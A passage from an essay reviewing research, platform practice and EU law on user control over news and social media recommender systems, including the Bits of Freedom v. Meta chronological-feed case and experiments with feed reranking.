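The Dutch and Belgian participants judged controls for an imaginary service, whereas *I must have clicked on something* (Einarsson, Petrucci and colleagues, 2025) examined how people react to recommendations based on their own reading. In the study, 24 readers of the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet* used new accounts for two weeks. Each person then looked at six lists: two based on similar readers, two based on similar articles and two of the site's most-read stories. After individual interviews, the participants compared their lists in groups.

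Most readers liked the idea of personal recommendations, but the interviews showed that clicks were a poor measure of their interests. One man came to the site for Formula 1 and sometimes opened entertainment stories out of curiosity, though never in his office. A woman who liked football was annoyed to get stories about a local club she disliked. The newspaper's headlines also hid what the articles were about, so people skipped stories they would have wanted and opened ones they didn't, which gave the recommender misleading data in both cases.

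Because of an error, one of the lists contained only automatically written articles about house sales. Some participants noticed that something had gone wrong, while others looked for an explanation in their own lives. One wondered whether they had "unconsciously clicked something", and another remembered that a neighbour had recently sold a house. A different participant took the housing stories as a sign that the newspaper was pushing an agenda.

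Einarsson and colleagues found that people tended to blame themselves more than the system for bad recommendations. They argue that personalisation makes readers feel partly responsible for what a news site shows them, a responsibility that used to belong to editors. But the participants could influence the recommendations only by clicking or not clicking, and they couldn't find out what effect any click had.

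When readers blame themselves for a recommender's faults, the publisher may not learn of them, as with the fake sliders in earlier experiments. Explaining why the app recommended each story could prevent some of this, because the app would have had no clicks to show as the reason for the housing list.

The interviews may have encouraged people to look for causes in their own behaviour, since the researchers had just asked them why they clicked on things. The newspaper's reputation also affected their judgement. One participant would have been more worried if a serious newspaper had used the same algorithms, because they went to *Ekstra Bladet* mainly for lighter news. Several participants preferred to get an overview of the day from editors first, then recommendations for their special interests.

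### Why trust is a poor test

Other studies survey readers to find out what makes them accept a news recommender. Shin (2020), in *How do users interact with algorithm recommender systems?*, proposes a model in which readers use their impressions as mental shortcuts. Few people can inspect a recommender, so they rely on whether it seems transparent and accurate. Readers who think it is both also tend to find it convenient and useful. Trust links these impressions to how people respond to the system.

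Statisticians call a variable in this position a mediator. As an invented example, suppose that in a survey each extra point of perceived transparency goes with 0.5 points more trust, and each extra point of trust goes with 0.4 points more satisfaction. The path through trust then accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of satisfaction for each point of perceived transparency. Mediation models combine their estimates in the same way.

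A survey can estimate both links without showing that either is causal. Someone who already likes a newspaper may rate its recommender highly for transparency, trust and satisfaction. Many of the Belgian testers said their trust in a recommender would depend on which newspaper ran it, which gives this explanation some support.

Even if the model is right about causes, it covers only how transparent and accurate a system seems. A version of the news app that meets the reader's standard could earn the same trust as one that doesn't. The first might show the council stories the reader asked for, with a short explanation. The second might have a more polished explanation but keep showing celebrity stories, which the reader attributes to their own clicks.

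Trust still matters when designing controls, because suspicious readers may never use them. Shin's *Expanding the Role of Trust in the Experience of Algorithmic Journalism* (2020) combines a survey of Korean users with interpretive methods to examine how trust affects readers' satisfaction with algorithmic news services and their adoption of them. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) reports that transparency and control together can make a system seem more trustworthy, with weaker results for transparency alone.

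### Sliders against votes

Tintarev, Knijnenburg and Willemsen review other people's work in *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation* (2024) and report no experiment of their own. They give examples of explanations and interactive controls that changed what readers intended to read or did read. They also note that researchers have rarely tested these features in live systems, which limits what anyone can conclude about their effects on behaviour and opinions, and they call for more realistic studies.

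In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) measured how people's choices changed the recommendations, though they did not use a live news service either. In late 2021, they gave 102 American voters a recommender with 35,000 real political articles, each rated for political stance from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Everyone voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half the participants could also use two sliders for each of 11 topics, one to set how much of the topic they wanted and one to set its political stance.

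The recommender scored each article like this:

score = 0.4 × predicted upvote + 0.6 × (topic match + stance match) / 2

The two matches compare the article with the person's profile, which came from a questionnaire at the start. Votes changed only the first term, while sliders changed the profile. People without sliders could therefore influence only 40% of the score, so those with sliders were likely to move their recommendations further.

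The sliders' positions showed the actual mix among the 200 highest-ranked articles. When someone moved a slider, the system searched for profile values that would produce the requested mix, then ranked all the articles again. Participants in Harambam and colleagues' study had suggested something similar, with sliders that start from what a person already reads.

Liu and colleagues measured how extreme each person's top 200 articles were, on a scale from 0 (all centrist) to 2 (all very liberal or very conservative). The table shows the average change over the session.

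| Recommendations at the start | Sliders and votes | Votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Most extreme third | −0.40 | −0.01 |
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 |

People who started with fairly extreme articles used the sliders to move towards the centre, and those who started near the centre moved slightly outwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers may look for a "sweet spot" between the two. The evidence for the differences between the groups is modest. In each third, the difference was statistically significant by the usual test, but not after correcting for testing several hypotheses at once.

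The news became less varied as it became less extreme. The researchers measured diversity on a scale from 0, if all the articles had the same stance, to 1, if the five stances had equal shares. It fell by 0.17 for people with sliders and by 0.16 for people without them. A move to the centre can easily reduce diversity. For example, if half of someone's articles are rated −2 and half +2, diversity is 0.43, but it drops to 0 if all of them are replaced by articles rated 0.

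The slider set only the average stance, which is 0 in both of these cases. A reader who wanted to hear from both sides on taxes would have put the slider in the middle and might have got only centrist articles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that readers can't use the sliders to ask for several views on one topic, and that adding this option would complicate the interface. The Diplomat's alternating order is a simpler way to show several views, if its two groups do differ in their politics.

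People given more control through sliders said they enjoyed the reading less than people without sliders, perhaps because the sliders took effort or led them to articles they disagreed with. However, they felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work.

The people without sliders provided the clearest evidence against relying on readers' impressions. At the end, most agreed that the system had shown them politically diverse articles. When the researchers showed each of them a chart of the stances of the articles they had seen and asked again, agreement dropped substantially. If the researchers had asked only the first time, they would have counted these readers as satisfied with the diversity of their news.

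### Controls in working news services

Publishers and news aggregators commonly let readers declare their interests, but researchers have paid these settings little attention. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn’t) Teach Us About Building*, Higley, Burke and colleagues report that they searched for news recommendation papers that used declared interests, because they were building a news service, and could not find any.

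Publishers' live tests of personalisation often don't address what readers want from it. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test on a major Norwegian news site that mixes editors' choices with algorithmic ones. Readers who got some personalised stories clicked on more of what they saw and had to navigate less to find it. The title refers to the publisher's control over personalisation, and more clicks can't show whether readers got the news they would have asked for.

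Google's Preferred Sources, introduced in 2025, gives readers control on a much larger scale. People choose outlets they want to see more often in Top Stories, the news box in Google's search results. The reader who wants council news could choose the local paper. This avoids having to decide which articles are about the council, but the reader may also see more of the paper's football reports, and the feature helps only when they search.

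Higley and colleagues built POPROX, a service that has sent American subscribers a daily newsletter of Associated Press stories since January 2025. Outside researchers can use it to test their own recommenders on people who have agreed to take part. Subscribers rate 14 broad topics on a five-point scale from "Not at all interested" to "Very interested", and can change their ratings at any time.

The team's model learns a person's interests from the headlines they click on, so it can't use those ratings directly. Higley and colleagues therefore write a short definition of each topic and feed it to the model as if it were a headline. The system scores each story on how well it fits the topics a person likes, then subtracts a score for how well it fits the topics they dislike. It merges the resulting ranking with one based on clicks.

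Suppose a subscriber likes politics and dislikes sport. A story about public money for a stadium might score 0.6 for interest and 0.5 for disinterest, and subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.1. A story about an election might score 0.8 and 0.1, which leaves 0.7. Subtraction is a sensible way to treat a story that belongs to two topics, although the subscriber may have wanted the stadium story because it is about politics.

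The method works acceptably for people with narrow interests. It may work less well for people with several unrelated interests, because the model represents each person as a single list of numbers, and a list halfway between gardening and foreign policy may be close to neither. The reader who wants council news needs to be able to name places and organisations as well. The team would like to allow this but expects it to take a lot of work.

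Higley and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the preferences work. They think changing a preference should noticeably affect the newsletter, but the usual tests of a recommender measure how well it predicts clicks, and few measure whether it follows users' stated preferences. For now the team relies largely on "taste-testing", looking at the recommendations and judging whether they seem right, and is not satisfied with that.

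POPROX has most of what a better test would need. It records what each subscriber received and read, and Clemson University's *Is it possible to get your daily news in a smarter way?* mentions a short survey every Friday. The team could compare each subscriber's newsletter with and without their topic ratings. It could then send each version to a random half of the subscribers for several weeks and ask in the Friday surveys whether the news matched what they had asked for.

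*POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab* describes a five-week experiment the service has already run with 120 American readers, in which researchers adjusted the mix of topics and places in the newsletter. Readers both received and read more varied news. The researchers chose those adjustments, but a trial of the topic ratings would show whether readers can change their own news as effectively.

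## When users' values conflict with those of editors, platforms and the public

A control that gives readers exactly the news they ask for can still work against other people's interests. An editor may think readers should also see news they didn't ask for, such as a report about a flood. A platform may earn less when readers leave early. People attacked in a post have no say in whether others see it.

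### Readers and editors

*My friends, editors, algorithms, and I* (Thurman, Moeller and colleagues, 2019) analysed a 2016 survey of 53,314 people in 26 countries, who had judged three ways of selecting news online. On the whole, they thought an algorithm guided by their own past reading was a better way to get news than selection by editors and journalists. They thought less of an algorithm guided by their friends' reading. In earlier experiments, however, people had said they would rely on an expert more than on an algorithm.

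When the Reuters Institute at Oxford asked again for its *Digital News Report 2023*, 30% of people approved of news selection based on past reading, six points fewer than in 2016, and 27% approved of selection by editors. Past reading is a revealed preference, and neither survey covered news selected according to readers' stated requests, so the answers show some scepticism about editors but not a demand for control. People also care how the personalisation works. Thurman and colleagues cite an American survey in which 45% wanted, or might want, news tailored to their interests, but only 17–29% did if the tailoring relied on tracking their browsing.

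Many readers also want some news in common with everyone else. *Interested in Diversity* draws on a representative survey of 1,556 Dutch adults in 2015. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.5 for "there is some news everybody should know about" and 5.4 for "everybody should have access to more or less the same basic news". A newspaper that depends on loyal subscribers has good reason to give such readers a varied selection. When they read it, the recommender learns to keep the selection varied.

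The same survey found a group of younger, less educated people who saw little news outside personalised channels and had little concern about variety. If a recommender followed these readers' preferences, nothing would prompt it to show them variety. User controls could widen the gap between them and other readers, since a variety slider mainly helps people who already want variety. Publishers could instead give everyone more variety by default, though *Interested in Diversity* cites research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

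The best argument for editors is that nobody can ask for a story they don't know exists. A reader who requests council decisions won't think to ask about a councillor's undisclosed contracts until a reporter uncovers them. For *It's just a robot that looks at numbers*, Alaqabawy, Satwani and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine journalists in Colorado and Texas. The journalists wanted recommenders to favour original reporting that matters to a community, and complained that popularity decides what readers see. One wished people knew that "top does not mean most important" in a list of top stories.

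Readers can reply that a news site's recommender may not follow its editors' values either. Van Es and Nguyen (2026), in *Balancing Needs and Values*, held workshops and interviews with journalists, editors, chief editors and technical staff at a leading Dutch news platform about what its recommender should do. The staff tended to prioritize technical features that served immediate business goals. Van Es and Nguyen attribute this to practical constraints, not bad intentions, and found that some staff misunderstood how recommenders work. A reader who gives up control in deference to the newsroom may therefore get recommendations that serve the platform's business goals.

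Research offers little help in telling the difference. In *Where are the Values?* (2024), Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on news recommenders and identified 40 values that researchers had discussed, such as diversity and transparency. Most of the work was about algorithms, and researchers often tested these only on how accurately they predicted readers' choices, without measuring the value itself, such as how diverse the recommendations were.

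The review also describes interviews with journalists, data scientists and product managers at quality newspapers in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The interviewees wanted recommenders to respect editorial autonomy and offer a broad range of information, but also to provide the personal relevance, usability and surprise that readers want. In another study that Bauer and colleagues cite, a news organisation made its recommendations more timely without losing accuracy, so editors and readers don't always have to trade one value for another.

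When users' values conflict with those of editors, publishers have some simple tools. *Agency Aspirations* (2024) lists several from earlier research: editors can give each story a weight or a maximum lifetime, let the recommender draw only from a pool they have approved, and keep opinion pieces out of it. The BBC's head of product for news told Thurman and colleagues that the BBC would keep showing everyone the same set of top stories chosen by editors.

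Young British readers in *Agency Aspirations* said they wanted more influence over their news. The researchers then built a prototype that sorted each reader into one of 16 "News Personality Types", told them their type and let them change it. The 16 people who tried it were reluctant to intervene. Perhaps they found the types accurate enough, but their reluctance suggests that readers will often keep whatever an editor or engineer sets at the start.

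### Why a platform might offer a weak control

Editors and readers disagree about what people need to know. A platform funded by advertising also has a financial interest in how long readers stay. Suppose a reader sees 40 adverts a day in a feed based on their behaviour and 30 in a chronological one. If the chronological setting stays on, the platform loses 10 adverts a day. If the setting resets whenever the reader closes the app, and the reader remembers to restore it one time in five, the platform loses an average of 2. A team that tests both versions for revenue will choose the one that resets, even if nobody set out to frustrate users.

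Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, accused Meta of steering people in this way. It said that Facebook and Instagram hid their non-profiled feeds behind a logo, and that people who chose those feeds lost direct access to features such as private messages.

Platforms also have a reasonable case. Advertising pays for a service that users get free, and people may leave a chronological feed sooner because they find it dull. The heaviest social media users told YouGov that they prefer algorithmic feeds. These reasons support making the algorithmic feed the default, but they don't justify discarding a user's deliberate choice to turn it off.

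### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), *Recommender system transparency*, requires online platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations, why those criteria matter and how users can change them. If a platform offers several options for ordering content, users must be able to switch at any time, with a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from where the content appears.

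Article 38, *Recommender systems*, also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automatically evaluating a person from their personal data. Amazon asked the EU's General Court to exempt its store from this duty in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), and lost.

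These rights are narrow. Article 27 requires a platform that offers several options to make them easy to reach, but it doesn't require a platform to offer more than one. Article 38 lets users turn profiling off but gives them no way to say what they want instead. A platform can comply by adding a chronological feed, which is of little use to a reader who wants council news unless they already follow the right accounts.

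The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) advises platforms to present their recommender options equally and not to nudge people towards the one based on profiling. It also says platforms should not keep collecting and processing personal data for profiling while a user has the option without profiling turned on.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken these rules. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right to set a chronological feed* (Golunova, 2025) explains that Meta offered chronological feeds but made them hard to find and switched people back to the profiled feed after they closed the app. The court considered this a "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's choices, because having to choose repeatedly wears them down. It ordered Meta to remember the choice when people closed the app or moved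 to another section, and to make the option easier to find in several places.

The table shows how the case developed, based on the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Fabbri's analysis in *Ineffective by design* (2026), and Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | The District Court gives Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million |
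| 28 October 2025 | The Court of Appeal suspends enforcement until 31 December |
| 6 January 2026 | Meta introduces the changes, but about 4% of users keep the old version until at least mid-March |
| 10 March 2026 | The Court of Appeal upholds the orders and raises the maximum penalty to €10 million |
| May 2026 | Bits of Freedom announces that Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court |
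| August 2026 | After repeated tests, Bits of Freedom concludes that Meta now appears to obey all the orders |

Bits of Freedom had asked for an urgent ruling because of the Dutch election on 29 October. The suspension came the day before the vote, so people voted before Meta had to change anything. Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should end with the election. Fabbri observes that if both arguments had been accepted, Meta would never have had to comply. The changes ultimately took Meta about three months.

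The penalty was also small for Meta. Bits of Freedom asked for a maximum of €100 million, but the court set it at €10 million, which Meta earns in less than an hour. Meta changed its apps anyway, perhaps because openly defying a court would have harmed it more in other ways.

The ruling leaves two of Bits of Freedom's complaints unresolved. The group objected that a small downward arrow on Instagram's iPhone app doesn't tell people they can switch feeds, but the appeal judges, who had no user tests to rely on, thought most users would recognise a dropdown menu. The judges did not rule on the features that people lose in the feed without profiling, because Bits of Freedom had not made a formal claim about them.

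The orders remain provisional and cover only users in the Netherlands. Meta's appeal no longer challenges the finding that it broke the DSA, but the company plans to contest that finding in full proceedings. The Supreme Court will review whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and won't reconsider the facts. According to Fabbri, a win for Meta could let it restore the old design, while a win for Bits of Freedom could influence courts across the EU.

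Meta has argued that such questions belong to the European Commission and other regulators, not to courts in individual countries. A single rule would spare platforms from building a different interface for each country. However, Fabbri notes that as of July 2026 the Commission had issued no official interpretation of the requirement for an accessible control. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the judge had interpreted existing European rules, not created a stricter national one.

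### Where enforcement stands

The European Commission has concentrated on harm to users. In July 2026 it provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design on Facebook and Instagram, including highly personalised recommendations. In November it announced a similar provisional finding about TikTok's main feed in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed shows, which the Commission calls a "rabbit hole".

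The case relies on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that other large platforms with similar feeds have the same duties.

The TikTok case also concerns user control. The Commission says TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). It wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people explicitly say they want, not on signals such as how long they watch. Its proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

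Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists and other experts. They won't reveal their exact test methods because platforms could tailor their systems to the tests, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the results. TikTok can still challenge the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, a far stronger incentive than the Dutch penalty.

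If other courts follow German ones, giving users control over their feeds could reduce a platform's legal risk. In September 2026, a Frankfurt court held Meta liable for scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram (Stan, 2026, *German court rules Meta liable for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*). The court decided that Meta's algorithms disqualified it from the protection that EU law gives to services that merely host other people's content. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, describes a German ruling that named Mastodon and Bluesky as networks that could keep this protection. Hof says the court misunderstood how Bluesky's feeds work but finds its reasoning about user control useful.

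### When a feed suits its reader and harms others

Some harms fall on people other than the user. For example, the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences left out many attacks on readers' own political side but few attacks on their opponents.

One popular remedy is to turn the algorithm off. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this remedy, which researchers ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, they gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed instead of the usual one. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram.

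People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, which gives Meta a commercial reason to make that feed hard to find. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts, but about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge, so the public has little reason to expect chronological feeds to make politics less divisive.

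The comparison between the usual and chronological feeds may not reflect normal conditions. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that the experiment ran while Meta was taking emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The usual feed therefore probably contained less misinformation than at other times, which would make the chronological feed look worse.

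A later experiment on X found that a feed algorithm's effects can persist after users turn it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on some political questions, but those who switched the other way did not move in the opposite direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Users who choose the option that Article 38 guarantees may therefore still see a feed partly shaped by the algorithm.

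### Ranking for the public's sake

Researchers can give the algorithm a different goal instead of removing it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science*. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and changed their feeds for ten days with a browser extension. An LLM identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, or hostility to the other party.

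In one experiment, some participants saw fewer hostile posts, and in another, some saw more. Everyone rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 points warmer, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers found no difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans. They compare its size to about three years of change in American attitudes, but ten days is too short to show whether it lasts.

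Jonathan Stray, who later worked on MySky, organised the Prosocial Ranking Challenge with colleagues. Teams submitted ranking algorithms meant to benefit society, and the organisers tested five of them on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. They randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to one of the five algorithms or a control group for six months around the 2024 election.

| Outcome | Average effect of the five algorithms |
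|---|---|
| Index of hostility between the parties | −0.03 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, support for political violence | No detectable effect |

The effect on hostility is tiny for any one person, and about the size Cunningham and colleagues found for most large changes to ranking. It could still matter across a whole country, especially since people would spend almost as much time on the platforms. However, participants also reported more bad experiences on social media, a small harm to them for the sake of a public benefit they had not chosen. That benefit was a change in attitudes, with no sign of less support for violence.

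Researchers chose the goals in both studies. A critic could fairly object that this lets a few experts, and the LLM they instruct, decide which political speech people see. The software might classify a post as hostile because it condemns a politician for trying to overturn an election, even though citizens may need to read it. Such posts are usually legal, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated people's freedom to gather information as a fundamental right.

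But ranking by engagement also favours some political speech over the rest, and users never agreed to that either. Democracies routinely limit what people may do for their own benefit when it harms others. Lowering a post in the feed is a mild limit, since anyone who wants the post can still find it.

### Who sets the weight

A simple formula can express the conflict:

final(u,i) = s(u,i) − λ h(i)

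A recommender can rank posts by s(u,i) − λh(i), where s(u,i) is how well post i suits user u, h(i) is the harm it may do to others, and λ is the weight on that harm. Suppose an angry attack has a suitability score of 0.8 and a harm score of 0.9, while a calm argument has scores of 0.6 and 0.1. If λ is 0, the attack ranks first. If λ is 0.5, the argument ranks first, with 0.55 to the attack's 0.35. The two tie when λ is 0.25. Researchers can estimate the effects of each value of λ, but someone has to choose one. The same is true of the weight a news app gives to stories that editors consider important.

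| Arrangement | How it might work in the news app | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| User choice within limits | Readers choose eight of the ten stories through their settings, and editors choose two | Readers can't opt out completely, and editors have to fit everything essential into two places |
| Defaults set by editors | Everyone starts with the editors' mix and can replace it | Nothing guarantees that a reader who changes the settings will see important news |
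| Collective decision | Readers or their representatives decide how much election coverage everyone gets | Speed and a close fit to each person, and the minority has to accept the result |

Limits protect other people most reliably, because a user who enjoys hostile posts can't switch those posts back on. They are also the easiest to abuse, because a platform could describe a rule that protects its revenue as a safety limit. Platforms should therefore have to publish each limit and the reason for it.

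Defaults preserve more freedom, at least in principle. Few people change them, so they are useful for showing variety to readers who would never ask for it. But the readers most determined to avoid a subject are also the most likely to change them, so defaults are a poor defence against a small group that seeks out extreme material.

Collective decisions are the most legitimate way to set rules that bind everyone, because the people affected can take part. WeBuildAI's participants voted on how to distribute donated food, and a newsroom could run a similar vote. Alaqabawy and colleagues suggest giving each goal, such as original reporting or variety, a software agent that votes on the order of stories alongside the ordinary recommender. An agent votes more often if recent lists have neglected its goal, and less often if the reader is unlikely to respond to the stories it ranks highly. This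 could balance several goals without fixed weights, but people would still have to decide which goals get an agent. Journalists who compete for readers might also exaggerate the importance of their own stories.

A news app can combine these arrangements. Readers have the best claim to choose topics, tone and format, since they bear most of the consequences. Editors are well placed to set the defaults and fill a few reserved places, because they know about stories readers haven't heard of yet. Platforms shouldn't limit posts that harm others without a decision by people who answer to the public, such as legislators. The hardest cases are those in which the user is the person harmed, such as an unhappy teenager who keeps watching sad videos. Watching is weak evidence of what the teenager wants, so the platform should first ask and follow the answer. But if the teenager sincerely asks for more,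 the platform has to choose between respecting the request and protecting them. A stricter limit is easier to defend for children than for adults.

Whoever decides what a recommender shows, outsiders need to be able to check that the platform complies. After the Dutch ruling, Bits of Freedom spent months testing Meta's apps with help from users and legal and technical experts. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different versions to different groups. When testers saw the wrong screen, they could not tell whether they had found a bug, an experiment or a refusal to comply.
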